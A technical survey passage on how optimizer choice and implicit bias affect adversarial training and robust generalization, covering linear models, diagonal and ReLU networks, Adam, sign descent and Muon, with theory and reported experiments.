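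Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, prove rates of this kind for steps of finite size. They rewrite training as a game in which one player chooses the classifier, another weights the training examples, and, in adversarial training, one more player per example chooses its perturbation. They then bound the shortfall using known results on how quickly such players learn. The table gives their bounds for adversarial training with $m$ examples and $T$ steps, up to constants.

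| Perturbation norm | Normalized gradient descent | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
| $l_p$ with $1<p\le2$ | $(\log m)/T$ | $(\log m)/T^2$ |
| $l_p$ with $2<p<\infty$ | no bound given | $(\log m)/T$ |
| l-infinity | no bound given | no bound given |

The best earlier bounds were of order $1/\sqrt T$ for l2 attacks and $(\log m)/\log T$ for the other norms. With $m = 1{,}000$ examples and $T = 10{,}000$ steps, $(\log m)/\log T$ is 0.75 and $(\log m)/T$ is 0.0007. The new rates match the fastest ones known for ordinary training, so adversarial training of linear models need not take more steps than ordinary training.

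Feng and Paudice confirm that the analysis behind these results doesn't extend to L-infinity attacks. The obstacle is probably the sensitivity that Mehouachi and Jabari found in their fixed-point equation. On a linear model, this means that for finite $p$ above 2, the best attack changes very steeply when a weight is near zero, and for $p=\infty$, it jumps when a weight changes sign.

The slower rate for finite $p$ above 2 fits this explanation, and the jumps at $p=\infty$ also cause the oscillations in Feng and Paudice's construction. The proof for infinitely small steps covers l-infinity attacks, so the difficulty with these attacks comes from steps that move a weight past zero.

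### What separability assumes

Ordinary separability is a mild condition when a model has many features. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, some $w$ gives every example the score $y_i$ and so separates the data. Separability fails if two identical inputs have different labels.

Separability under attack is a stronger condition than ordinary separability. The attack radius must be smaller than the largest $l_p$ distance possible between the decision boundary of a linear classifier that labels every training point correctly and the training point nearest to it. This distance is at most half the distance between any two training points with different labels. If two such points differ by at most 0.1 in every entry, no classifier, linear or not, can withstand l-infinity attacks of radius 0.05 on both.

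Li and colleagues prove that above the largest separable radius, the worst-case loss has a unique minimizer at finite weights. The same weights minimize the ordinary training loss plus an explicit penalty $\lambda\|w\|_{p^*}$, for some $\lambda$ that depends on the radius. Because the worst-case loss is convex, every optimizer that minimizes it converges to these weights, whatever its weight norm, so implicit bias no longer affects the result. For the point $(2,1)$ and l-infinity attacks of radius above 2, the weights are zero, because any nonzero weights give a negative worst-case score.

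## Which weight norm suits which perturbation norm

Fitting the training data under attack does not guarantee robustness on new data. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) mention a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 that classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. They also cite a result by Schmidt and others that learning to distinguish two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions robustly takes about $\sqrt d$ examples, while ordinary learning takes a number that doesn't grow with $d$.

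The optimizer's norm $r$ determines which of the many linear classifiers that fit the training data is reached. An obvious candidate is $r = p^*$, the dual of the perturbation norm, since the attack and the optimizer then push training toward the same classifier. Whether that classifier also generalizes best depends on how easily training overfits under each norm.

### Fitting coin flips

One can estimate the danger of overfitting by asking how well a set of classifiers could fit pure noise. Replace the labels with coin flips $\sigma_i = \pm1$, find the classifier in the set whose scores agree best with them, and average over all the flips. For linear classifiers with $\|w\|_r \le W$, this gives the Rademacher complexity

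$$\mathfrak{R} = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \max_{\|w\|_r\le W} \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle = \frac{W}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i x_i\Big\|_{r^*},$$

where the second form is just the definition of the dual norm. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the complexity shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. For $r=2$ it is at most $W\max_i\|x_i\|_2/\sqrt m$. For $r=1$ it is at most $W\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}/\sqrt m$, which depends on the number of features only through a logarithm.

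With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the set satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The loss is the ramp loss, which is 1 for a score on the wrong side of zero, 0 for a correct score of at least 1, and linear in between. The same inequality holds under attack if worst-case scores replace ordinary ones throughout, including in the complexity term.

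### What the attack adds

Yin and colleagues bounded the complexity under l-infinity attacks, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to any $l_p$ attack:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R} + \frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt m}\,D, \qquad D = \max\big(d^{\,1/p^*-1/r},\,1\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that the attack lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. This contributes $-\varepsilon\bar\sigma\|w\|_{p^*}$ to the fit, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the coin flips and typically has size $1/\sqrt m$. If $\bar\sigma$ is negative, a classifier fits the flips better by making $\|w\|_{p^*}$ as large as it can, which is $WD$. The extra term arises because the attack gives the classifiers an adjustable offset between $-\varepsilon WD$ and 0.

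The factor $D$ is the largest $l_{p^*}$ norm of any vector with $l_r$ norm 1. For l-infinity attacks with l2 control of the weights, the vector with $d$ equal entries of $1/\sqrt d$ reaches this maximum. Its l1 norm is $\sqrt d$, so $D = \sqrt d$. The table gives $D$ for 512 features.

| Attack | l1 control | l2 control | l-infinity control |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 22.6 |
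| l-infinity | 1 | 22.6 | 512 |

Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound,

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; \max\Big(\mathfrak{R},\; \frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt{2m}}\,D\Big),$$

which is never less than about 41% of the upper one. The dimension factor is therefore a real property of the complexity, and a cleverer proof can't remove it.

Awasthi and colleagues recommend any $r$ between 1 and $p^*$, because the dimension factor $D$ is then 1. For a fixed $W$, a larger $r$ allows more classifiers and so makes the training data easier to fit. This favors matching the norms by setting $r=p^*$, the largest value that keeps $D$ at 1. For l-infinity attacks, $p^*=1$, so $r=1$ is the only value in this range. In experiments on linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, Yin and colleagues found that an l1 penalty could reduce the adversarial generalization error, as their theory suggests.

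### How large the weights have to be

Tsilivis and colleagues object that this argument compares different norms at the same $W$. A classifier needs weights of a certain size to fit the data, and that size depends on the norm used to measure it. A vector with 512 entries of $\pm1$ has an l1 norm of 512 but an l2 norm of only 22.6, so $W$ can be much smaller under l2 control.

To make the comparison fair, they assume that some true weight vector $w^\star$ labels every possible input correctly, even under attack. Scale $w^\star$ so that its worst-case score is always at least 1. Training can then reach zero ramp loss with $W = \|w^\star\|_r$. For l-infinity attacks, the classifier with the largest robust margin has, up to the term with $\delta$, a robust error of at most

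$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\|w^\star\|_1\sqrt{2\log(2d)} + \varepsilon\|w^\star\|_1\Big) \quad\text{for } r=1,$$

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2\|w^\star\|_2 + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^\star\|_2\Big) \quad\text{for } r=2.$$

The second term in each bracket comes from the attack. Matching the norms still makes this term as small as possible, because $\|w^\star\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|w^\star\|_2$. If l2 control has the better bound, the advantage comes entirely from the first term, which is present even without an attack.

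Which term dominates depends on how many entries of the true weights and of the inputs are nonzero. The table works out the two brackets for $d=512$. Nonzero entries are $\pm1$, "dense" means that all 512 are nonzero, and "sparse" means that four are. (Rescaling $w^\star$ multiplies both columns by the same number.)

| True weights | Inputs | Bracket for l1 control | Bracket for l2 control |
|---|---|---|---|
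| dense | dense | $1906 + 512\varepsilon$ | $512 + 512\varepsilon$ |
| sparse | dense | $14.9 + 4\varepsilon$ | $45.3 + 45.3\varepsilon$ |
| dense | sparse | $1906 + 512\varepsilon$ | $45.3 + 512\varepsilon$ |
| sparse | sparse | $14.9 + 4\varepsilon$ | $4 + 45.3\varepsilon$ |

When both are dense, the attack terms are equal and l2 control is better only by the logarithmic factor. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore expect l2 to perform slightly better without an attack and the two to perform similarly at larger radii.

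Sparse true weights with dense inputs favour l1 control even without an attack, and the attack widens the difference.

When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, l2 control works better even against an l-infinity attack. Word counts can have this structure, since a document contains few of the possible words but many words may carry a little evidence. An input with four nonzero entries has a score of at most 4, and the attack lowers it by $512\varepsilon$, so the true weights can withstand the attack only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/128$. In that range the attack term is below 4, which can hardly change the comparison because the ordinary terms differ by more than 1,800.

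If both are sparse, the bounds for l1 and l2 control are about equal without an attack, apart from the logarithm, but the dimension factor multiplies the radius only in the l2 bound. With the numbers in the table, l1 control has the smaller bound once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.26. Tsilivis and colleagues single out this case because the disadvantage of l2 control appears only under attack.

### Simulations with linear models

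Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data with labels $\mathrm{sign}\langle w^\star,x\rangle$, varying the expected number of nonzero entries in the weights and in the inputs. They compared three training methods:

- gradient descent on a linear model, which favours a small l2 norm;
- coordinate descent on the same model, which favours a small l1 norm;
- gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which writes each weight as a difference of two squares and so also tends towards a small l1 norm.

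If the attack radius is too large, no classifier fits the attacked training set. To choose the radius, the researchers first ran coordinate descent without an attack. By the convergence theorem, this finds the classifier with the greatest possible l-infinity distance to the training points. They called that distance $\varepsilon^*$ and trained against l-infinity attacks with radii below it. For each method, they then measured the robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on new data) at the radius used in training.

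With sparse true weights (four nonzero entries out of 512) and dense inputs, the two l1-type methods already had smaller gaps than gradient descent in ordinary training. The difference grew in adversarial training at a radius of $\varepsilon^*/4$, as the bounds suggest.

With dense weights and dense inputs, all three methods generalized about equally well in ordinary training. Under attack, when training examples were few, the generalization gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. This equals the difference in test accuracy only if the methods fit the attacked training set equally well. The attack radius probably contributes too, because adding examples can lower $\varepsilon^*$ but not raise it. If the radius is a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon^*$, the attacks are strongest for the smallest training sets.

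The exception was the case with dense true weights and very sparse inputs, where coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues remark that this agrees with their bounds, which were less favorable to coordinate descent and diagonal networks in this case.

Coordinate descent's lead, averaged over training-set sizes, grew as the radius rose from 0 to $\varepsilon^*/4$, but at large enough radii the two methods began to perform the same. At $\varepsilon^*$, every weight norm favours the same classifiers. Slightly below it, only classifiers close to these still separate the attacked training data, which limits how much the two methods' solutions can differ.

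The choice of optimizer can still matter at $\varepsilon^*$ if several classifiers tie. For example, with a single training point $(1,1)$ labeled $+1$, every direction with non-negative weights gives a decision boundary at l-infinity distance 1 from the point.

### Why the bounds missed the dense case

A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. In the dense case, the bounds are also far too large to constrain the error rate, which can't exceed 1. With 1,024 examples, dividing the brackets in the table by 16 gives about 119 for l1 control and 32 for l2 control before any attack.

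The lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues concerns the complexity of a whole set of classifiers. It shows that the set contains classifiers able to fit noise, but the optimizer may never select one, so the bound doesn't help here.

The dense simulations also violate an assumption behind the bounds. Their inputs are Gaussian, so some lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, and an attack can make even the true weights misclassify them.

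### Exact errors for Gaussian inputs

For Gaussian inputs one can do better than a bound. If the entries of $x$ are independent standard normal variables, the normalized score $\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|_2$ is standard normal too, whatever $w$ is. The attack moves it towards the wrong side by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The robust error is therefore the ordinary error plus a boundary error, which is the probability that a point is classified correctly but has a normalized score smaller than this shift. Without label noise, the ordinary error is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the true weights. The boundary error depends only on $\theta$ and the shift.

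Under l-infinity attacks, the shift is $\varepsilon$ for a classifier that uses one feature and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for one that uses all $d$ features equally. For example, with 512 features whose true weights are equal, we can compare a classifier that uses all the true weights with one that keeps only half of them.

| Radius | Robust error of the true weights | Robust error with half the features |
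|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 35% | 39% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 47% |

Dropping half the features raises the ordinary error from 0 to 25% but lowers the robust error at a radius of 0.03. Although neither classifier is useful at that radius, the shift towards fewer features is why l1 control can work better even when every feature matters equally.

The weights in the example are given. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the robust error of weights learned from data. They minimize the worst-case loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$, and let the number of examples $m$ and the number of features $d$ go to infinity with a fixed ratio $\alpha = m/d$. In this limit, the error depends on the inner product of the learned weights with the true ones, and on the $l_2$ and $l_{p^*}$ norms of the learned weights.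 We can calculate these three numbers by iterating a small system of equations, and so find the error without training a model.

A comparison of penalties with $r$ equal to 1, 2 and 3 under l-infinity attacks used the best $\lambda$ for each. The l1 penalty gave a lower robust error than the l2 penalty when the radius was large and examples were scarce. This agrees with the simulations in the dense case, which the bounds did not capture. As $\alpha$ went to zero, the boundary error vanished for $r=1$ but not for $r=2$ or $r=3$.

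That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because with almost no data, every method's ordinary error should be close to 50%. The l1 solution is therefore mostly making guesses that an attacker can't change. The comparison is more informative at moderate $\alpha$, where the classifiers have learned something.

Vilucchio and colleagues also looked for the best $r$ at each attack radius, with as many examples as features. The best $r$ was 2 without an attack and moved smoothly to 1 as the radius grew. At intermediate radii it lay strictly between the two, so neither gradient descent's usual norm ($r = 2$) nor the dual of the attack's norm ($r = 1$) was best. They believe no earlier theory had described this gradual transition.

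The dual norm's advantage extends beyond l-infinity attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues also consider attacks limited by $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta \le \varepsilon^2$, where $\Sigma$ is a positive definite matrix that makes some features harder to change than others. The dual norm is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w}$. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the attacker can change the second feature only a tenth as far as the first, and a weight on the second feature adds a hundredth as much to the squared dual norm as an equal weight on the first. Penalizing this norm gave the lowest robust error among the penalties they tried, and its advantage grew with the radius $\varepsilon$.

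These results concern explicit penalties, whereas an optimizer's implicit bias corresponds to a penalty whose $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Tuning $\lambda$ can offset some of the harm from a poor $r$, but an optimizer run to convergence has no $\lambda$ to tune. The best $r$ for an optimizer could therefore differ from the best $r$ for a tuned penalty at the same radius.

### The matched l2 case, step by step

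Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyzes the path of stochastic gradient descent during training against l2 attacks. The weight and perturbation norms are therefore both l2, and Sabelli does not compare this choice with another weight norm. Each update uses one new example, drawn from a mixture of two Gaussian classes. As the dimension grows, the random path of the adversarial risk converges to a deterministic curve, which Sabelli describes by a system of differential equations.

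In linear regression, the update shows what the attack does. Half the worst-case squared loss on an example with residual $a = y-\langle w,x\rangle$ is $\tfrac12(|a|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\eta\,\big(|a|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)\Big(\mathrm{sign}(a)\,x \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big).$$

The first part is a step towards fitting the example, as in ordinary training, but longer, because it has $|a|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ where ordinary training has $|a|$. The second part shrinks the weights like an l2 penalty whose strength depends on $|a|/\|w\|_2$ and so changes during training. For a single Gaussian class, Sabelli proves that the risk behaves, up to constants that don't depend on the dimension, like that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate and an l2 penalty that both adapt in this way. If the process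 converges, its limit is the solution of a ridge regression.

The attack also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary regression without label noise, the residuals and the steps are both zero at the solution, so a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to it. Under attack, the factor $|a|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ stays positive as long as the weights are nonzero, and individual examples keep moving the weights. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate then guarantees steady progress towards the minimizer of the adversarial risk.

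## What changes in neural networks

In a linear model, the optimizer updates the same weights that define the classifier. A neural network computes its classifier from parameters spread over several layers, so a small norm of the parameters can correspond to a small value of a different norm of the predictor. For example, gradient descent on linear convolutional networks favours predictors whose Fourier coefficients have a small l1 norm. Diagonal linear networks are a simpler example.

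### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network computes the score

$$f(x) = \langle u_+^2 - u_-^2,\; x\rangle ,$$

where $u_+$ and $u_-$ are vectors of parameters and the squares apply to each entry. It can represent every linear classifier and nothing else, with weights $w = u_+^2 - u_-^2$.

To see which $w$ gradient descent favours, fix $w$ and look for the smallest parameters that produce it. For entry $i$, the two squares must differ by $w_i$. If both are positive, lowering both by the same amount leaves $w_i$ unchanged and makes the parameters smaller. At the minimum one square is therefore zero and the other is $|w_i|$, so

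$$\min_{u_+^2-u_-^2=w}\; \tfrac12\big(\|u_+\|_2^2+\|u_-\|_2^2\big) = \tfrac12\|w\|_1 .$$

The calculation holds whatever other constraints $w$ must satisfy. So among all parameters that classify the attacked training set with a worst-case score of at least 1, those with the smallest l2 norm give the predictor with the smallest l1 norm. This is why gradient descent on diagonal networks behaved so much like coordinate descent in the simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues.

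The training path shows how the sparsity arises. Take the single point $(2,1)$ with label $+1$, the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and start every parameter at $u_0$. By the chain rule, each parameter's gradient is proportional to the parameter itself, so large parameters grow faster. With $s$ for the loss added up over training time, the solution is $w_i = 2u_0^2\sinh(4x_i s)$, and

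$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{1}{2\cosh(4s)} .$$

The ratio starts at one half, as in gradient descent on $w$ itself, and falls to zero. How fast it falls depends on the starting size. When $w_1$ reaches 10, the ratio is 0.29 for $u_0=1$ and 0.03 for $u_0=0.1$.

The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests, because it guarantees convergence in direction only to a stationary point (a KKT point). Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum but need not be one. For the point $(2,1)$ without an attack, $(\tfrac12, 0)$ has the smallest l1 norm among predictors with a score of 1. The predictor $(0,1)$ also comes from a stationary point, although its l1 norm is twice as large and its boundary is half as far from the training point in the l-infinity norm. Gradient descent converges to that direction if both parameters behind the first weight start at exactly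 zero, because their gradients are then zero too. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that one can prove global optimality for separable data by extending earlier techniques, but they haven't done so.

### Homogeneous networks

The theorem is due to Lv and Zhu (2022) and applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers, and a diagonal network has $L=2$. As Tsilivis and colleagues state it, the theorem concerns gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the worst-case exponential loss, and assumes that

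- the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the parameters;
- the worst perturbation of each training point stays the same when one multiplies all parameters by a positive constant;
- the worst-case loss tends to zero.

The parameters $u$ then converge in direction to a stationary point of

$$\min_u\; \tfrac12\|u\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y_i f(x_i+\delta;\,u)\ge 1 \text{ for all } i .$$

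An exact attacker easily meets the condition on the attack. Rescaling the parameters multiplies all scores by the same factor, so the lowest score stays the lowest, and the attacker only has to break ties consistently. FGSM and PGD with normalized steps are also scale-invariant because they use only the direction of the gradient, but they may not find the maximum that the theorem requires. The third condition fails whenever the network can't fit the attacked training set.

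Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem describes the size of the parameters, and one still has to translate this into a property of the classifier. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\max(0,\langle v_j,x\rangle)$, the method used for the diagonal network works again. Multiplying $v_j$ and dividing $a_j$ by the same positive number doesn't change $f$, and the parameters are smallest when $|a_j| = \|v_j\|_2$. Gradient descent therefore favours a small value of

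$$\sum_j |a_j|\,\|v_j\|_2 ,$$

which acts like an l1 norm across hidden units and an l2 norm within each unit. This is not the dual norm of any of the usual attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even for a model that is linear in fixed nonlinear features of the input, nobody knows how to compute the margin under attack without further assumptions. For networks, then, experiments have to show which optimizer gives more robustness.

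### Sign gradient descent on MNIST

Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using random subsets of MNIST. They compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent, which they found easier to use on networks than other steepest descent methods. In ordinary training, the choice of optimizer hardly affected test accuracy. Under l-infinity attacks of radius 0.2, robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign gradient descent, averaged over three random seeds. Networks trained with either optimizer classified every attacked training image correctly, so the difference lies in how well they generalize.

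The linear theory would have suggested the opposite order, since it links sign gradient descent to resistance against l1 attacks.

Sign gradient descent, unlike gradient descent, also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines while robust training accuracy keeps improving. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias, which takes effect late in training, may cause or dampen this decline, but they didn't test the idea separately.

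In convolutional networks with bias terms, the order reversed and gradient descent performed better. Its advantage grew with a larger radius and a smaller training set. Tsilivis and colleagues don't find the reversal surprising, because reparameterizing a linear model is enough to change the bias of gradient descent. But these networks also had to distinguish all ten digits, so the task changed along with the architecture, and we can't tell from these runs whether the architecture alone caused the reversal.

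### Adaptive optimizers

Before these experiments, Khoury (2020) studied whether the optimizer affects robustness. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* compared gradient descent and its variants with adaptive methods such as Adam.

The theoretical part uses a linear regression problem that Wilson and colleagues designed to make adaptive methods generalize badly. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature that is 1 for that example alone, and each negative example has five such features. When adaptive methods start at zero, they give useful and useless features weights of the same magnitude, and the resulting model labels every new example positive. Non-adaptive methods find the perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm, which classifies all new examples correctly.

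With 50 training examples of each class, the adaptive solution has 303 nonzero weights, and an l-infinity change of about 0.01 is enough to make it misclassify a new example that it had classified correctly. The non-adaptive solution withstands changes of about 0.25. A classifier that used only the first feature would withstand any change below 1, but neither kind of method finds it.

The adaptive solution's weights have a small l-infinity norm, which by duality protects against l1 attacks. Khoury remarks that one might have expected it to protect against l-infinity attacks instead. On the positive examples, which the adaptive solution classifies correctly, an attacker needs an l1 change of 3 to reach its decision boundary, compared with about 1 for the non-adaptive solution.

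Khoury also proves that in linear regression with l2 adversarial training, the worst-case loss has a single minimizer for almost every radius, so any reasonable optimizer reaches the same final model. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Khoury trained 190 models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 82 of them adversarially, and used 150 to choose settings and 40 for the final tests. The non-adaptive methods consistently produced more robust models than the adaptive ones.

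### Muon's update and its spectral ceiling

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Let the gradient $G$ have the singular value decomposition $P\Sigma Q^\top$. Its polar factor $PQ^\top$ keeps the singular directions and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, much as the sign function replaces every nonzero entry with $\pm 1$. The polar factor has the largest inner product with $G$ among all matrices of spectral norm at most 1, so its negative is the steepest descent direction in that norm. For example, if $G$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, the polar factor is the identity matrix.

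In practice, Muon applies this operation to $M_t$, a running sum of past gradients in which older ones count for less. With step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the update is

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\,\mathrm{polar}(M_t).$$

Computing an exact polar factor takes too long for large matrices, so Muon approximates it with the Newton–Schulz iteration. Its simplest form divides $M_t$ by its Frobenius norm (the l2 norm of its entries) and then repeats $X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X$ a few times. Each iteration changes a singular value $s$ to $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

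Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, derive a limit on how large the weights can grow. An exact polar factor has spectral norm 1, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2 \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W_t\|_2 + \eta ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The two terms balance at $1/\lambda$, and the norm can never exceed the larger of $1/\lambda$ and its starting value. An inexact polar factor raises this ceiling slightly, and without weight decay there is no ceiling.

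The spectral norms of the layers matter for robustness because they bound the network's sensitivity to its input. If the activations never stretch distances, as with ReLU, the chain rule gives $\|J\|_2 \le \prod_\ell \|W_\ell\|_2$ for the Jacobian $J$ of the logits. A change $\delta$ to the input therefore changes the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2$. For residual networks, a similar product over blocks replaces the product over layers.

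At realistic settings, the ceiling is far too high to guarantee robustness. Yan and colleagues use $\lambda=0.0005$, which gives a ceiling of 2,000 per layer. An l-infinity change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of up to 1.74, so a network with only one layer at the ceiling would need a logit margin of about 4,900, and each further layer at the ceiling multiplies this by 2,000. They call their robustness theorem "a structural statement rather than a usable robustness certificate", and they don't claim that the ceiling is tight. In their training runs, the largest layer norms stayed between about 1 and 55.

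The ceiling isn't unique to Muon either. By the same argument, sign gradient descent with weight decay has a higher ceiling of $\sqrt{mn}/\lambda$ for an $m\times n$ matrix. Small spectral norms also did not go with robustness in their measurements. On the smallest network, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimizers and also the lowest robust accuracy. This fits the finding of Roth and colleagues that a global penalty on layer spectral norms hardly helps. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of the singular values may matter more. On the smallest network, the average ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value stayed near 5 for Muon and SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small batch) and rose to about 50 for AdamW.

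A second theorem bounds how much one Muon step lowers the worst-case loss. To first order, the decrease is $\eta$ times the sum of the gradient's singular values, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a larger guaranteed decrease than SGD's. But the polar step is also longer. If the gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1, the polar step has Frobenius length $\sqrt2$ per unit of step size and lowers the linear approximation of the loss by 3.1. A gradient step of the same length would lower it by 4.2. The theorem also assumes that the worst-case loss is smooth in the weights, which can fail when several perturbations produce the same maximum loss.

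### Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs: an 18-layer residual network (PreActResNet-18), two wide residual networks (WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each network separately with SGD, AdamW and Muon. The attack was ten-step APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. Some runs used a single norm, covering each of the three, and others alternated between l-infinity and l1.

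The table gives robust accuracy in percent after l-infinity training, measured under l-infinity attacks of the same radius. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

| Network | SGD, best | Muon, best | AdamW, best | SGD, last | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81 | 43.86 | 39.64 | 41.73 | 43.68 |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.11 | 46.71 | 42.47 | 37.23 | 43.81 |
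| WRN-34-20 | 41.12 | 46.58 | 42.59 | 39.17 | 46.76 |
| ViT-B | 30.97 | 30.36 | 12.12 | 26.15 | 19.93 |
| ViT-L | 34.26 | 31.79 | 12.85 | 25.61 | 23.03 |

With early stopping, Muon beat SGD only on the two wide residual networks, by 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points. It beat AdamW on every network, and AdamW came close to failing on the transformers. L-infinity training of WRN-34-20 took 52 hours and 29 minutes with Muon, barely longer than the 51 hours and 47 minutes with SGD. Muon also learned faster early on. On PreActResNet-18 with alternating attacks, it reached 40–44% accuracy against the union of the attacks by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was at 25–35%.

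The gains on the wide networks may be partly due to a weak SGD baseline. SGD's best accuracy falls from 45.81% on the smallest convolutional network to 41.12% on the largest, although larger networks usually do better in adversarial training. The set-up lists a single initial learning rate, 1.0, for all convolutional networks, and a rate that suits Muon's normalized updates may not suit SGD. The tables also don't report the spread across repeated runs.

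For l1 and l2 training, the "best" checkpoints are misleading because Yan and colleagues chose them by l-infinity accuracy. After l1 training of WRN-34-10, SGD's "best" checkpoint has 33.27% accuracy against l1 attacks, while its last has 51.04%. Muon's advantage over SGD is about 20 points at the "best" checkpoints and 7 at the last.

Yan and colleagues also report AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10, but these are identical to the APGD results for all three optimizers. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the results don't count as independent confirmation. Two other 100-step attacks do support the ranking, with Muon ahead of SGD by 2.9 points under PGD and 2.5 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

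On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, the optimizers ranked differently. After alternating l-infinity and l1 training, a 50-layer residual network had 22.22% accuracy under l-infinity attacks on 2,000 validation images when trained with SGD, 19.04% with Muon and 7.62% with AdamW. Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's result to its sensitivity to the learning rate at this scale and leave further tuning to later work.

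### Whether Muon keeps its spectral bias

If Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the linear theory suggests that it should maximize the margin measured in that norm. Fan and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 for linear classification by Muon with exact polar factors. When the input is a matrix, duality implies that the resulting classifier is as robust as possible in the nuclear norm, meaning that its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the training points when the size of a change to the input is the sum of the change's singular values.

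Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that practical Muon loses this bias. With a fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations and the usual small constant in the normalization, it converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. By duality, that classifier is the most robust to l2 changes to the input.

The reason lies in how Muon normalizes a very small gradient. To avoid dividing by zero, the standard implementation divides by $\|G\|_F + c$ with $c = 10^{-7}$. Once the gradient is much smaller than $c$, the result is close to $G/c$, a tiny matrix. The standard method then applies five iterations of a fifth-degree polynomial, which multiply a tiny singular value by about $3.44^5 \approx 485$ and so keep the ratios between the singular values intact. The update becomes

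$$\frac{485\,\eta}{c}\,G \;+\; \text{terms of order } \|G\|_F^2 ,$$

which is a gradient step plus a small error. Wu and colleagues show that the errors have a finite sum over all of training, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. Since the weights grow without limit, both have the same limiting direction.

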